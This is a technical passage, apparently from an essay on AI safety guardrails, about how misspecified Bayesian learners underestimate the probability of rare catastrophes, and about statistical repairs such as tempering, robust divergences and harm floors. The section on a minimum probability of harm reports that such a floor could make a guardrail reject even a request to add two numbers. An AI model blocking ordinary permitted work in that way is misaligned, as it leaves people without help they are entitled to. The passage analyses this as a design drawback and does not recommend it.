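Some harms come in degrees, and moderately bad outcomes can then reveal an error about the worst ones. Allen and colleagues split the probability of an extreme outcome into two factors:

P(Y > t + x) = P(Y > t) · P(Y > t + x | Y > t).

Y is the outcome, t is a high threshold and x is the amount by which Y exceeds t. A forecast is tail calibrated if, as t rises, it gets both the frequency and the severity of exceedances right. Checking only one of these can mislead. A forecast may put the chance of exceeding each high threshold at a tenth of its true value and still correctly describe how far outcomes go beyond it. Another may get the frequency right on average but distinguish dangerous days from safe ones so poorly that it underestimates the severity every time.

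This check would quickly expose the normal curve fitted to Student-t data. Of 10,000 observations, about 120 would lie more than three standard deviations from the mean, while the fitted curve predicts 27. About 30 percent of those 120 would also lie more than four standard deviations from the mean, while the curve predicts 2 percent.

But the definition describes a limit as the threshold rises, and real data run out at some finite threshold. The check therefore assumes that whatever produces the worst outcomes also shows up in the moderately bad ones. It would miss the outlying group that made up 1 in 100,000 of the data in an earlier example. In that example, values beyond four standard deviations are only about 10 percent more common than the fitted curve predicts. A sample of 10,000 observations couldn't reveal that difference, even though the curve badly understates how often values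 exceed six standard deviations.

For a yes-or-no catastrophe, engineers can look at precursors, such as near misses or the failure of one safeguard. Counting them is not enough. Suppose 15,000 observations include 150 precursors, none of which became a catastrophe. Precursors occur 1 percent of the time, and by the rule of three, at most 3/150 or 2 percent of them escalate. Multiplying the two gives 2 in 10,000, the same bound as before. The number of precursors cancels out:

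(150/15,000) × (3/150) = 3/15,000.

The gain comes from getting evidence about escalation without waiting for precursors to occur. If engineers could safely stage 3,000 precursors and none escalated, the bound would fall to about 1 in 100,000, which would otherwise take 300,000 clean observations. This assumes that staged precursors escalate as often as real ones and that every catastrophe starts with a precursor of this kind.

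Assuming how precursors combine takes less data, but it is much riskier. Butler and Finelli imagine three versions of a program that vote on each output, so that the system fails only when at least two versions fail together. Each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, the system would fail about 3 times in 10 billion hours. Suppose instead that it fails once in 10 million hours. A 100-year test would have a 92 percent chance of showing no joint failure. By the rule of three, that result would support an upper limit of about 3 failures per million hours. The estimate based on independence is more than 10,000 times lower, and that difference would rest entirely on an assumption that is false in this example.

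Experiments can refute the assumption that programs fail independently when failures are common enough to observe. In an experiment described by Butler and Finelli, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than expected if the versions failed independently. A result consistent with independence would have been less informative, because independence among unreliable programs doesn't establish it among very reliable ones.

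Stress tests deliberately put a system into dangerous conditions. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this works for many mechanical products because engineers know what stresses them and the products' response changes smoothly as the stress increases. A bridge that holds twice its intended load will probably hold the intended load. But software often fails on a particular combination of inputs, so surviving a heavy load is little evidence that it will handle the next unusual case.

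Simulation makes very long tests possible, especially for a system that acts rarely. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that receives one input a month could complete the aviation test in 16 days if each simulated input took a tenth of a second. For a system that receives ten inputs a second, the test would take over a million years. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that cheaper computing had made extensive simulated testing feasible, but that doubts about the test set-up, and about the program that judges whether each result is correct, limit how much confidence the test can give. A simulator built on the learner's own world model would share its blind spots. If both assumed that damage grows linearly with the size of an action, for example, the simulated tests would confirm the mistake.

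### The chance that the model is wrong

A harm estimate far below what the record supports thus depends on the soundness of the model behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put this into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and let S mean that the argument behind the estimate is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | S) · P(S) + P(X | not S) · P(not S).

A risk report supplies only P(X | S), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose this is 1 in a billion, the chance of a serious flaw in the argument is 1 in 1,000, and the chance of catastrophe if there is a flaw is also 1 in 1,000. The total probability of catastrophe is then just over 1 in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

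A sound argument doesn't need a true theory. Ord and colleagues require the theory and the model to be adequate, meaning accurate enough for the question, and the calculation to be correct. Newtonian mechanics, for example, is false but adequate for many purposes. Likewise, a learner whose hypotheses are all false needs its favoured hypothesis to be adequate for estimating the harm, and a posterior weight close to one doesn't show that it is.

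Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received the scrutiny that leading ones do. They treat such rates as a lower bound on how often papers have serious flaws, because many flawed papers are never retracted. These figures don't transfer directly to an AI system's world model, but they make a one-in-a-billion chance of error hard to believe.

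Ord and colleagues argue that if the case for a near-zero risk is flawed, the true risk is probably higher than reported, because almost any other value is higher. It is harder to estimate how likely the catastrophe would be if the argument failed. Their figure of 1 in 1,000 is only an illustration, and the overall risk estimate depends heavily on it. An estimate can therefore be believable when it is below the chance of a flaw, as long as the catastrophe would be unlikely even if the argument failed.

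The rule of three can help here because it doesn't depend on the argument. After 15,000 observations of the action without harm, the harm probability is roughly 2 in 10,000 at most, even if the model is wrong. With that ceiling, Hypothesis A's figure of 1 in a billion could satisfy a guardrail limit of 1 in a million only if the chance of a relevant flaw were below about 0.5 percent. The rule gives no ceiling for an action that nobody has tried.

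*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the argument to courts that must assess experiments at the frontier of science. It reports that Michelangelo Mangano, speaking at a conference on catastrophic risk, cited probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. If the chance of a flaw in the supporting argument is even 1 in a million, the 10⁻⁴⁰ contributes almost nothing to a judge's estimate of the danger.

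The chance of a flaw can never reach zero, but Ord and colleagues point out that a second, independent argument reduces it. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsound and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are unsound is 1 in a million. As with the reactor safeguards, multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the flaws are independent. Ten hypotheses that all assume normally distributed noise may agree that an action is safe, but they count as only one argument about extreme outcomes because they share that assumption.

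## Changing how the posterior learns

Bayes' rule drops hypothesis B because the log score combines B's performance on ordinary forecasts and on its harm forecast into a single total. Statisticians who expect their models to be wrong have proposed several other ways to update. For a guardrail, the important properties of each are which hypothesis it favours in the long run and how long B stays in the credible set. Under ordinary updating, the posterior eventually concentrates on A, and B stays in the set for about 15,000 observations when the cut-off α is one in a million.

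### Tempering

A tempered posterior raises the likelihood to a power w, usually below 1:

weight of τ ∝ P(τ) · τ(D)ʷ.

This multiplies every difference in log score by w. It doesn't change which hypothesis has the highest score, so with a fixed w the posterior still concentrates on the KL-closest hypothesis, only more slowly. At w = 0.1, B stays in the set for about 150,000 observations, and the chance of a catastrophe in that time is 78 percent, compared with 14 percent at w = 1.

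But tempering also weakens the evidence from the catastrophe. At w = 0.1, a catastrophe multiplies B's odds by 2.5 instead of 10,000, and about 9,000 ordinary observations still cancel that increase.

Statisticians often use tempering to correct the width of a posterior. For the learner who assumed a standard deviation of 1 when the true value was 3, setting w to 1/9 makes the 95 percent intervals three times wider and restores their coverage. Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, tested four ways of choosing w from data. All four worked in some examples, but in others the misspecification was too severe for any of them. *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties* (2026) also concludes that generalised posteriors are no "panacea" for calibrating uncertainty. Even when tempering succeeds, the interval covers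 the KL-closest model's value, so a well-calibrated interval for A's harm probability can exclude the true probability every time.

### What SafeBayes repairs

Grünwald and van Ommen tested SafeBayes, an algorithm for choosing w, on the regression problem described earlier, in which the posterior favoured complicated curves although the closest hypothesis was a flat line. SafeBayes tries a range of powers, from 1 down to 1/256 in the main experiment. For each power, it goes through the data in order. At each point, it computes the tempered posterior from the earlier points, then calculates the average log loss on the current point for a single hypothesis drawn at random from that posterior. It chooses the power with the smallest total loss.

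Scoring each hypothesis separately is the important step. The averaged forecast in this problem had a good log score, so standard Bayesian methods, which choose w by scoring the average, failed.

With 100 data points in the polynomial example, SafeBayes chose a power of about 0.4 and predicted well. In the main experiment, 4 of 50 input variables affected the outcome, and half of the data points were uninformative. SafeBayes needed about twice as much data as it did with a correct model, as one would expect when half the data carry little information. Raising the number of variables to 100 made ordinary Bayes worse but hardly affected SafeBayes. When the model was correct, SafeBayes did slightly worse than ordinary Bayes in this experiment.

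The drawer of coins shows why a smaller power helps. There, the expected odds of type C against the closest type, B, grew by 12.5 percent per toss, which broke the proof that the closest hypothesis stays in the credible set. With w = 0.44, the average factor is

0.7 × 1.5^0.44 + 0.3 × 0.25^0.44 = 0.9997,

so the expected odds no longer grow and the proof works again. Wu and Martin describe the general principle: for a small enough w, the tempered posterior is the ordinary posterior of a hypothetical model in which the closest hypothesis is exactly true.

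SafeBayes thus helps the learner reach the KL-closest hypothesis. Grünwald proved in 2012 that the average of the SafeBayes posteriors concentrates on that hypothesis if the ratios between the hypotheses' probabilities are bounded. In the catastrophe example, the KL-closest hypothesis is A. SafeBayes would usually choose w = 1, because any weight left on B raises the total loss. Over the whole record, that weight adds roughly 1 nat at w = 1 and 7 nats at w = 0.1. SafeBayes would therefore leave the harm estimate unchanged.

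### Putting a ceiling on the evidence

The power can also shrink as data accumulate. Miller and Dunson's coarsened posterior, as Jewson describes it, conditions on the data having fallen near the observed values instead of exactly on them. A common approximation is a tempered posterior with w = m/(m + n), where n is the number of observations and m is a number the designer chooses. The data then count as

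n · w = mn/(m + n)

observations, which never exceeds m. The log odds against a hypothesis level off at about m times its excess divergence. A hypothesis that starts with the same weight as the leader therefore stays in the credible set permanently if its excess divergence is below ln(1/α)/m.

B's excess divergence is 0.00092 nats. With α at one in a million, m can be at most 13.8/0.00092, or about 15,000, and should be somewhat lower to allow for chance. If the guardrail instead averages over the posterior, with a limit of one in a million, m can be at most 2,400. Either way, the posterior still favours A, but the guardrail keeps blocking the action however much data arrive.

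The drawback is permanent uncertainty. With m at 15,000, the learner's 95 percent interval for a fair coin's probability of heads stays about 1.6 percentage points wide even after a billion tosses. The problem is worse for harm estimates. Suppose an action is completely safe, but the class contains a hypothesis that matches the leader on ordinary data and gives harm a probability of q. That hypothesis has an excess divergence of about q, so it stays in the set whenever q is below 0.00092. The guardrail could then never approve the action under any limit on the probability of harm stricter than about 1 in 1,100.

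The right ceiling also depends on B's ordinary misfit, which designers don't know in advance. In the earlier example with long documents, m would have to be below 14, which is too few documents to learn much about anything else.

### Limiting the influence of surprises

Robust methods replace KL divergence with a measure that penalises surprises less. One that Jewson and colleagues recommend considering is the density-power divergence, which gives a hypothesis f the following score for an observation x:

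f(x)^β / β − [1/(1 + β)] · Σ f(y)^(1 + β), summed over all possible outcomes y.

As β approaches zero, this score becomes the log score, apart from a constant. With β = 0.5, the value used in the experiments, the first term is 0.0063 for an event the hypothesis gave a probability of 1 in 100,000, and 0.00006 for one it gave 1 in a billion. These values differ by only about 0.006, while the log scores differ by 9.2 nats. If the learner scores the harm record this way, a catastrophe raises B's odds by about 0.6 percent, rather than multiplying them by 10,000 as the log score would.

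The table applies four divergences to the two-hypothesis example. The ordinary data are fair coin tosses, which A describes exactly, while B gives heads a probability of 52.2 percent. Each divergence measures the errors about the coin and the harm separately. The last column shows how close to 50 percent B's probability of heads would have to be for B to beat A.

| Divergence | A's penalty for its harm error | B's penalty for its coin error | Coin error B can afford (percentage points) |
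|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.000082 | 0.0010 | 0.64 |
| Squared Hellinger | 0.0000049 | 0.00025 | 0.31 |
| Total variation | 0.000010 | 0.022 | 0.001 |
| Density-power, β = 0.5 | 0.000000042 | 0.00071 | 0.017 |

If B put the probability of heads at 50.5 percent instead, ordinary Bayes would settle on B and estimate the harm correctly. All three robust alternatives would favour A and understate the harm 10,000-fold, so the standard remedy for outliers would cause the error.

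The same thing happens in the experiment described earlier, where 1 percent of the data came from a separate, widely scattered group. The true probability of a value of 6 or more in either direction was about 1 in 230. It is 1 in 1.1 million under the KL-closest normal curve, and about 1 in 400 million under the curve closest by density-power divergence with β = 0.5.

The second curve fits the rest of the data better, so it is the right choice if the scattered values are recording errors, or if the decision depends mainly on typical cases. It could suit a harm sensor that often raises false alarms, because an ordinary posterior would treat each alarm as strong evidence. Jewson and colleagues regard the choice of divergence as a judgement for the decision maker, like the choice of prior. A guardrail's designer has to decide whether a recorded catastrophe is more likely to be an error or a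 sign of real danger.

The density-power method is harder to use with rich world models. It discounts any observation that has a low probability under a hypothesis, but in a model with many variables every complete observation has a low probability. Jewson and colleagues warn that a badly chosen power could make the learner disregard most of its data.

### Giving the harm more weight

General Bayes, which Bissiri, Holmes and Walker published in 2016, allows the opposite adjustment. It updates with

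weight of τ ∝ P(τ) · exp[−loss(τ, D)],

where the designer chooses the loss. If the loss is the total negative log score, this is Bayes' rule. To protect against a particular harm, the designer could use

loss per observation = −ln τ(O) − k · ln τ(H | O),

which counts the harm record k times. The posterior then favours B if k × 0.000082 exceeds 0.001, which happens when k is above about 12.

The weight has to apply to the whole harm record, including the observations without a catastrophe. If it applied only to the catastrophes, the best-scoring harm probability would be about k times the true one.

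Even a large k helps B only after a catastrophe. If k is 50, B loses 0.0015 nats with each uneventful observation, 0.001 for its ordinary misfit and 50 × 0.00001 for its higher harm probability. B therefore drops out of the credible set after about 9,200 observations, sooner than under Bayes' rule, and the chance of no catastrophe by then is 91 percent. The first catastrophe adds 460 nats in B's favour, and reversing that gain would take about 300,000 uneventful observations.

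A better version leaves the harm record at full weight and divides the ordinary log score by 50. The relative weights are the same, so the posterior still favors B in the long run. But B now loses only 0.00003 nats per uneventful observation, and it stays in the set for about 460,000 observations. The chance that no catastrophe happens in that time is 1 percent. The drawback is that the learner needs 50 times as much data to learn anything about the ordinary world.

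The first version also makes the learner overconfident, because counting one catastrophe 50 times makes the harm estimate look about seven times more precise than it is. Jewson points out that multiplying a loss by a constant changes the stated uncertainty but not which hypothesis the loss favours, so the scale needs separate calibration.

The estimate is also noisier, because the ranking depends on a few events. With k = 20, a million observations should include about ten catastrophes, and B ranks ahead only if there are at least seven. There is a 13 percent chance of fewer than seven.

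### Experiments with extreme losses

Loaiza-Maya, Martin and Frazier (2019), in *Focused Bayesian Prediction*, used this kind of update to forecast financial returns. They proved that, under standard conditions, the posterior concentrates on the hypothesis that does best on the score the user chooses. To focus on one tail, they used the censored likelihood score described earlier.

They simulated 2,500 daily returns with changing volatility and more extreme losses than gains. In their simplest class of hypotheses, shocks were normally distributed and each day's variance depended on the previous day's return. After an initial 500 days, the learner forecast each of the next 2,000 days, updating as it went. The table gives the average scores, where higher is better.

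| Update | Log score, all outcomes | Tail score, lowest 10% of returns | Tail score, highest 10% of returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bayes | −1.36 | −0.409 | −0.275 |
| Focused on the lowest 10% | −1.44 | −0.394 | −0.383 |
| Focused on the highest 10% | −3.01 | −1.416 | −0.240 |

Each focused update did best on its own tail. The improvement was only 0.015 for large losses, the outcomes most like a harm, and 0.035 for large gains. Focusing on the wrong tail hurt far more than focusing on the right one helped. The update focused on large gains scored about 1 nat per day worse than ordinary Bayes on large losses. Likewise, a designer who focuses the update on fires could make its estimate for floods much worse.

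The advantage of focused updating almost disappeared when Loaiza-Maya and colleagues used a better model class, mixtures of two richer models. Ordinary Bayes scored −0.390 on large losses and the focused update scored −0.387. On this measure, ordinary updating of the better class beat focused updating of the simple one.

They also tested the method on real daily returns for the S&P 500 and a US dollar index. A value-at-risk forecast is a threshold that daily losses should exceed only a stated fraction of the time. In every case, the tail-focused update brought the actual fraction closer to the stated one.

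The focused posteriors were less certain, as expected, because they use the data more narrowly. At every date checked, ordinary Bayes gave a narrower posterior for the average loss on the worst 10 percent of days. For large losses in the simplest class, focusing also showed a benefit only after about 600 forecasts.

Outcomes in these tails are much more common than catastrophes. A sample of 2,500 days contains about 250 returns in the lowest tenth, but the expected number of events with a daily probability of 1 in 100,000 is 0.025. The experiments therefore support tail-focused updating for harms that people have seen many times, but offer little support for using it on harms that have never happened.

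### Posteriors that aim at the forecast

The methods so far score each hypothesis separately and, without a ceiling on the evidence, usually end up with one. McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, score the averaged forecast instead. Their method chooses the weights Q that minimise

−(1/n) · Σ ln [average of τ(xᵢ) under Q] + KL(Q ‖ prior)/n.

Bayes' rule minimises the same expression with the logarithm inside the average. Moving the logarithm outside the average lets the learner benefit from combining hypotheses that predict different things well. As data accumulate, the weights settle on the mixture that predicts best, which is a single hypothesis only if no mixture does better.

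A mixture suits the catastrophe example because A is better on ordinary data and B is better on the harm. Let λ be B's weight. If the ordinary data are coin tosses, the mixture's ordinary misfit is 0.001λ², because its error about the coin is λ times B's error. Its harm probability is close to λ × 10⁻⁵. The total divergence is therefore about

0.001λ² + 10⁻⁵ · (−ln λ − 1 + λ),

which is smallest when λ is 0.068. A little of B costs almost nothing in ordinary accuracy and greatly improves the harm forecast.

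In the long run, then, B keeps a weight of about 7 percent. The averaged harm estimate is 1 in 1.5 million, which is about 15 times too low rather than 10,000 times. A guardrail with a limit of 1 in a million would still allow the action if it used this average. But if it used the highest estimate in a credible set, it would block the action permanently, because B's weight is far above any reasonable cut-off for the set.

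The method still uses the log score, so it protects less against rarer harms. If the catastrophe were 100 times rarer and the ordinary misfit stayed the same, B's weight would be about 0.7 percent and the averaged estimate would be about 140 times too low. Before the first catastrophe, the learner has no lasting reason in the data to include B, and chance variation in the coin tosses can push B's weight much lower.

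McLatchie and colleagues tested their method on about 78,000 galaxies and quasars, predicting redshift (how far an object's light has shifted toward longer wavelengths) from brightness and colour. Most objects had low redshifts, but a long tail had high ones. The ordinary posterior's prediction intervals were systematically too narrow at levels above 90 percent. The new posterior's intervals were much closer to their stated coverage, and its overall log score was better. McLatchie and colleagues think the tail events account for most of that improvement. As with the financial returns, tail events were common enough that the data contained many of them.

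They also prove that the forecasts become calibrated if some mixture of the hypotheses equals the truth. Otherwise, an error remains no matter how much data the learner has. Their proofs assume independent observations, and simple implementations are infeasible for models with many parameters. *Predictively-Oriented Kalman Filtering* (2026) extends the approach to systems that change over time, and its method outperformed existing robust filters when the model was systematically wrong.

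Mixing hypotheses can't raise the probability of a catastrophe above the highest value that any hypothesis in the class gives it. If every hypothesis puts the catastrophe at 1 in a billion or less, so does every weighted average of them, whichever rule sets the weights.

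## Enlarging the set of hypotheses

If every hypothesis puts the probability of the catastrophe at 1 in a billion or less, the learner needs new hypotheses. This suggests an optimistic reply to the whole worry about harm blindness, which is to keep adding hypotheses. With a small class, the learner must choose between A and B, but a rich class also contains a hypothesis with A's ordinary forecasts and B's harm probability, as well as hypotheses close to every other combination. As the class grows, its smallest KL divergence from the truth should approach zero. Once that divergence is well below the true probability of the harm, the closest hypothesis can't be far wrong about that probability.

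A richer class of hypotheses can remove errors that come from tying the harm to ordinary events. But this reply leaves out how much evidence the learner needs to find the good hypothesis, and it doesn't cover harms that the data can't reveal.

A simple way to enlarge a set of hypotheses is to add every mixture of its members. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (Bervoets, Faure and Renou, 2024) shows that a learner can get the same effect without listing the mixtures. After each observation, the learner moves only a fraction γ of the way from its old beliefs to the Bayesian update, and γ shrinks as data accumulate, for example as 1/n after n observations. If there are finitely many hypotheses and outcomes, the learner's forecasts converge to those of the mixture closest to the truth.

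This would help with the two safeguards that share a common cause of failure. Suppose the safeguards fail independently under every hypothesis, but each fails in 0.505 percent of emergencies under one hypothesis and nearly always under another. A mixture with about 0.5 percent of its weight on the second hypothesis matches the true rate of joint failure. But the method learns slowly from rare events. With γ equal to 1/n, a catastrophe at the 100,000th observation shifts the weight of any hypothesis by at most 0.00001.

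### Flexible models with fixed tails

A model is nonparametric if its complexity can grow with the data. One common type, the kernel mixture, adds up many shifted and stretched copies of a single curve, called the kernel. Mixtures of normal curves can approximate any distribution closely.

*On Posterior Consistency of Tail Index for Bayesian Kernel Mixture Models* (Li, Lin and Dunson, 2015) examines whether such models also learn how quickly probabilities fall toward the extremes. If a distribution has a tail index of a, the probability of exceeding x falls like 1/xᵃ for large x, so doubling x divides that probability by 2ᵃ. The Student-t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom has an index of 5, so doubling x divides the probability by 32. The normal distribution has an infinite index because its tail falls faster than any power of x.

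Li and colleagues proved that all finite mixtures of a given kernel have the same tail index. If the kernel is a Student-t with 3 degrees of freedom, every hypothesis has an index of 3, and no amount of data can change it. In many models with infinitely many components, the prior also fixes a single index, even if the kernel has a heavy tail. They found exceptions, such as mixtures of Pareto distributions with suitable priors, where the index can be learned from data.

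A posterior can converge to the true distribution and still underestimate the probability of extreme events. Convergence means that the estimated probability of exceeding any fixed level eventually becomes accurate. But at any sample size, the estimates for levels far enough beyond the data depend on the choice of kernel. If the true distribution has a heavy tail, normal kernels underestimate these probabilities by a factor that grows with the level.

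Convergence is also too slow to ensure accurate probabilities for rare catastrophes. Theorems about it often use the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of probabilities. Even if this distance falls to 1/√n after n observations, the learner could still give zero probability to an event whose true probability is 1/n. Such theorems therefore guarantee nothing about events too rare to be expected even once in the data.

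### Universal priors

Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, which Marcus Hutter extended to agents that act, enlarges the class to include roughly every way of assigning probabilities to data that a computer program could carry out. It gives shorter programs more prior weight. If the world's own probabilities are computable, the class includes them.

The guarantee follows from one inequality. The probability that the learner's averaged forecasts give to all the data so far is Σ P(τ) · τ(D), which is at least P(truth) · truth(D). The truth can therefore never lead the learner by more than ln[1/P(truth)] nats in total log score. By the chain rule, the expected lead is the sum of the KL divergences between the true probabilities and the learner's forecasts at each step, so

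total expected divergence, over any number of observations ≤ ln[1/P(truth)].

If each extra bit in a hypothesis halves its prior weight, a true hypothesis of 1,000 bits limits the total error to 693 nats, so the average error per observation must fall to zero. Cohen and Hutter use a related "merge or leave" lemma, which says that each rival hypothesis either loses its weight relative to the true one or ends up making the same forecasts.

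But a limit on total error allows a large relative error about a rare event to last a long time. An estimate 10,000 times too low adds about 8.2 nats to the total error per expected catastrophe, however rare catastrophes are. The error could therefore last through about 84 catastrophes before reaching the limit of 693 nats. If each observation has a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe, that would take about 8.4 million observations. For a true hypothesis of a million bits, which is still small for a model of the world, the limit allows about 84,000 catastrophes.

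The learner would probably do much better than this worst case. A universal class also contains a patched version of A, in which a short piece of code replaces A's harm probability with B's. If the patch takes 50 bits, the patched hypothesis's log-probability starts about 35 nats below A's and typically exceeds it after four or five catastrophes. If A's ordinary forecasts are good, the learner can therefore correct the harm estimate without finding the complete truth.

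This is the best case for the optimistic reply, but it still requires several catastrophes. The patched hypothesis starts with about 10⁻¹⁵ of A's weight, so a credible set with α at one in a million excludes it. It would typically enter after the third catastrophe. If the harm never appears in the data, only the prior can favour this patch over one that lowers the harm probability.

If the truth isn't computable, the learner can still rely on a hypothesis τ′ close to it. After n observations, the total expected divergence is at most ln[1/P(τ′)] + n · KL(truth ‖ τ′). A better approximation lowers the second term but usually needs a longer program, which raises the first. Unless the approximations get arbitrarily close to the truth, the average error per observation no longer has to approach zero.

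No computer can compute the universal prior exactly, either. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that computable approximations lose the guarantee of convergence. It cites an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam that every computable prior gives zero probability to some computable hypothesis. Convergence then depends on substantive assumptions about the world, beyond the assumption that it is computable.

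Similar assumptions determine whether two Bayesians with different priors come to agree. *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* (2025) studies when their forecasts merge. The classical condition is absolute continuity, which requires that one prior give positive probability to every event that has positive probability under the other. This condition does not determine how quickly they will agree on the probability of a rare event.

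### A minimum probability of harm

A much cheaper repair is to raise every hypothesis's harm probability by a small amount. Let ε be the minimum, or floor, and replace each harm probability q with

q′ = ε + (1 − ε) · q.

The probability of no harm becomes (1 − ε) · (1 − q), so the floor adds −ln(1 − ε), or about ε nats, to the log loss on each uneventful observation. With ε at 1 in 100,000, that is 0.00001 nats. The added loss is the same for every hypothesis, so it cancels when the learner compares them.

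In the two-hypothesis example, the learner still settles on A because its ordinary forecasts are better. But A now puts the probability of the catastrophe at just over 1 in 100,000, which is almost exactly right. If the class also contains a version of A without the floor, and no catastrophe happens, the version with the floor stays in the credible set for about 1.4 million observations when α is one in a million. If the true probability were 1 in 100,000, the chance of going that long without a catastrophe would be about one in a million. The learner therefore drops the version with the floor only after seeing strong evidence that the floor is too high.

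The repair can make a guardrail overcautious. A guardrail with a limit of 1 in a million would now reject everything, including a request to add two numbers, because its limit is below the floor. If the limit is above the floor, the repair has little effect. With a limit of 1 in 1,000, the floor has almost the same effect as lowering the limit to 0.00099. An action with a true risk of 1 in 100, to which A assigns a probability of 1 in a million, would still pass easily.

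A uniform floor can't distinguish dangerous actions from safe ones. A more useful floor would depend on how much experience we have with each kind of action. By the rule of three, 300,000 harmless trials of comparable actions would justify a floor of 1 in 100,000, while an untested action would get a much higher one. Someone would then have to decide which actions are comparable. A software patch may look like thousands of harmless earlier patches but still contain a new kind of fault.

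### A place for hypotheses nobody has proposed

Philosophers have considered a more general version of this idea. In 1970, Abner Shimony proposed that Bayesians consider only the hypotheses that someone has seriously put forward, plus a "catch-all" hypothesis that none of these is true. Wenmackers and Romeijn formalized this proposal as "open-minded Bayesianism" in *New theory about old evidence* (2015).

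The catch-all covers theories that nobody has worked out, so it is a set of probability assignments and doesn't give each observation a single probability. When someone proposes a new theory, the learner splits the catch-all into that theory and a smaller catch-all, which leaves the ratios among the old hypotheses unchanged. If A has a weight of 60 percent, B 30 percent and the catch-all 10 percent, a new theory might take 4 of the catch-all's 10 percentage points, and A would remain twice as probable as B.

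A catch-all hypothesis can set a minimum probability of harm. If it keeps a weight of 1 in 1,000 and the designer gives harm a probability of 1 in 100 under it, the total probability of harm is at least 1 in 100,000. Ord and colleagues used the same arithmetic for a flaw in a safety argument. Neither the 1 in 1,000 nor the 1 in 100 comes from the data, since Bayes' rule can change the catch-all's weight only if the catch-all assigns a definite probability to each observation.

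*On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that Wenmackers and Romeijn's method can fail to converge even after someone proposes the true hypothesis, because false theories made to fit the past data can keep being added. The paper solves this by restricting the prior weight of each new theory and giving it no credit for explaining past data better than the learner predicted them. The learner can then converge on the truth once someone has proposed it.

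This can delay the shift away from A after a catastrophe. Suppose that ten catastrophes have occurred in a million observations, and someone then proposes a hypothesis that combines A's ordinary forecasts with B's harm probability. If those observations counted towards its weight, the new hypothesis would lead A by about 82 nats, before any difference in prior weight. If they don't count and it starts with a weight of 1 in 1,000, it needs another catastrophe to overtake A. But a credible set with α at one in a million would include it immediately, so a guardrail using the set could respond before another catastrophe.

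### Estimating the tail from the largest observations

For harms that come in degrees, extreme value models break the link between the ordinary data and the tail directly. They ignore most of the data and fit a separate distribution to values above a high threshold t. For a wide range of distributions, the probability of exceeding the threshold by more than x is approximately

P(X > t + x) ≈ P(X > t) · (1 + γx/σ)^(−1/γ).

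This is the generalised Pareto distribution, where σ is a scale and γ describes the shape of the tail. A higher γ means a heavier tail. The approximation improves as the threshold rises.

In the earlier Student-t example, γ is 1/5. Suppose we set the threshold at three standard deviations and choose σ to match the true probability of passing four. The formula then gives a probability of 0.00061 of passing six standard deviations in either direction. The true probability is 0.00057, and the normal curve fitted to all the data gave 0.000000002.

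In *Accurate Bayesian inference for tail risk extrapolation in time series*, Carl, Padoan and Rizzelli (2025) developed a Bayesian version for data in which each value depends on earlier ones. They assume that the series keeps the same statistical behaviour over time, that the dependence between distant observations fades, and that the tail approaches the Pareto form fast enough. The model is still misspecified at any fixed threshold.

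An ordinary posterior for this model is computed as if the largest values were independent, so its credible intervals are too narrow when extremes cluster. Carl and colleagues estimate the strength of the clustering and widen the posterior accordingly. They prove that the adjusted intervals reach their intended coverage as the data grow, provided the error from using a finite threshold becomes small enough.

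The researchers tested the method on 5,000 simulated series for each setting. In one test, each value was 0.8 times the previous value plus a heavy-tailed random shock. For a series of n values, they used the largest 10 percent to estimate the level that the series should exceed on average once in n observations. The table shows how often the intervals contained the true level.

| Length of series | Ordinary posterior | Adjusted posterior | Non-Bayesian interval |
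|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 45% | 86% | 58% |
| 2,000 | 45% | 89% | 65% |
| 4,000 | 45% | 92% | 72% |

More data helped the adjusted posterior but not the ordinary one. The choice of threshold also matters. In another test, with 4,000 observations, the adjusted posterior's joint region for the shape and scale contained the true values 88 percent of the time when it used the largest 100 observations, but 22 percent when it used the largest 400, because too many of those came from outside the tail.

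These tests extrapolate only to about the edge of the data. The theory requires the logarithm of the extrapolation factor to be small compared with the square root of the number of extreme values. With the largest 100 of 1,000 observations, going from the threshold to a 1 in 100,000 event means extrapolating by a factor of 10,000. The logarithm of that factor is 9.2 and the square root of 100 is 10, so the condition is not comfortably met.

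The method also can't predict a new kind of harm. Like the tail calibration check, it assumes that whatever caused the largest observed values would also cause larger ones, so it would usually miss the rare outlying group in the earlier example. Data on past floods caused by rain are little help in estimating the chance that a dam will burst. And a yes-or-no catastrophe that has never happened has no largest observations to fit.

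### Hypotheses that leave some things open

In another approach, a hypothesis fixes some features of the world and leaves the rest open, instead of giving a probability for everything. Researchers in imprecise probability represent such a hypothesis by a credal set, which *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) defines as a closed convex set of probability distributions. The learner judges an action by its worst expected result over the set.

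In the two-hypothesis example, B is false because it gives heads a probability of 52.2 percent when the coin is fair. A partial version of B could specify only that heads has a probability between 47 and 53 percent and that the catastrophe has a probability of 1 in 100,000. That version is true, and Bayesian updating no longer has to favor A over it just because B's original forecast of the coin was slightly off.

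Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, extends this idea to agents that learn over time. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) explains its update rule. Each member of a set pairs a distribution with a running total. When an observation rules out some possible futures, the agent adds the value it would have received in them to the total instead of discarding it. This keeps later decisions consistent with the plan the agent would have chosen at the start.

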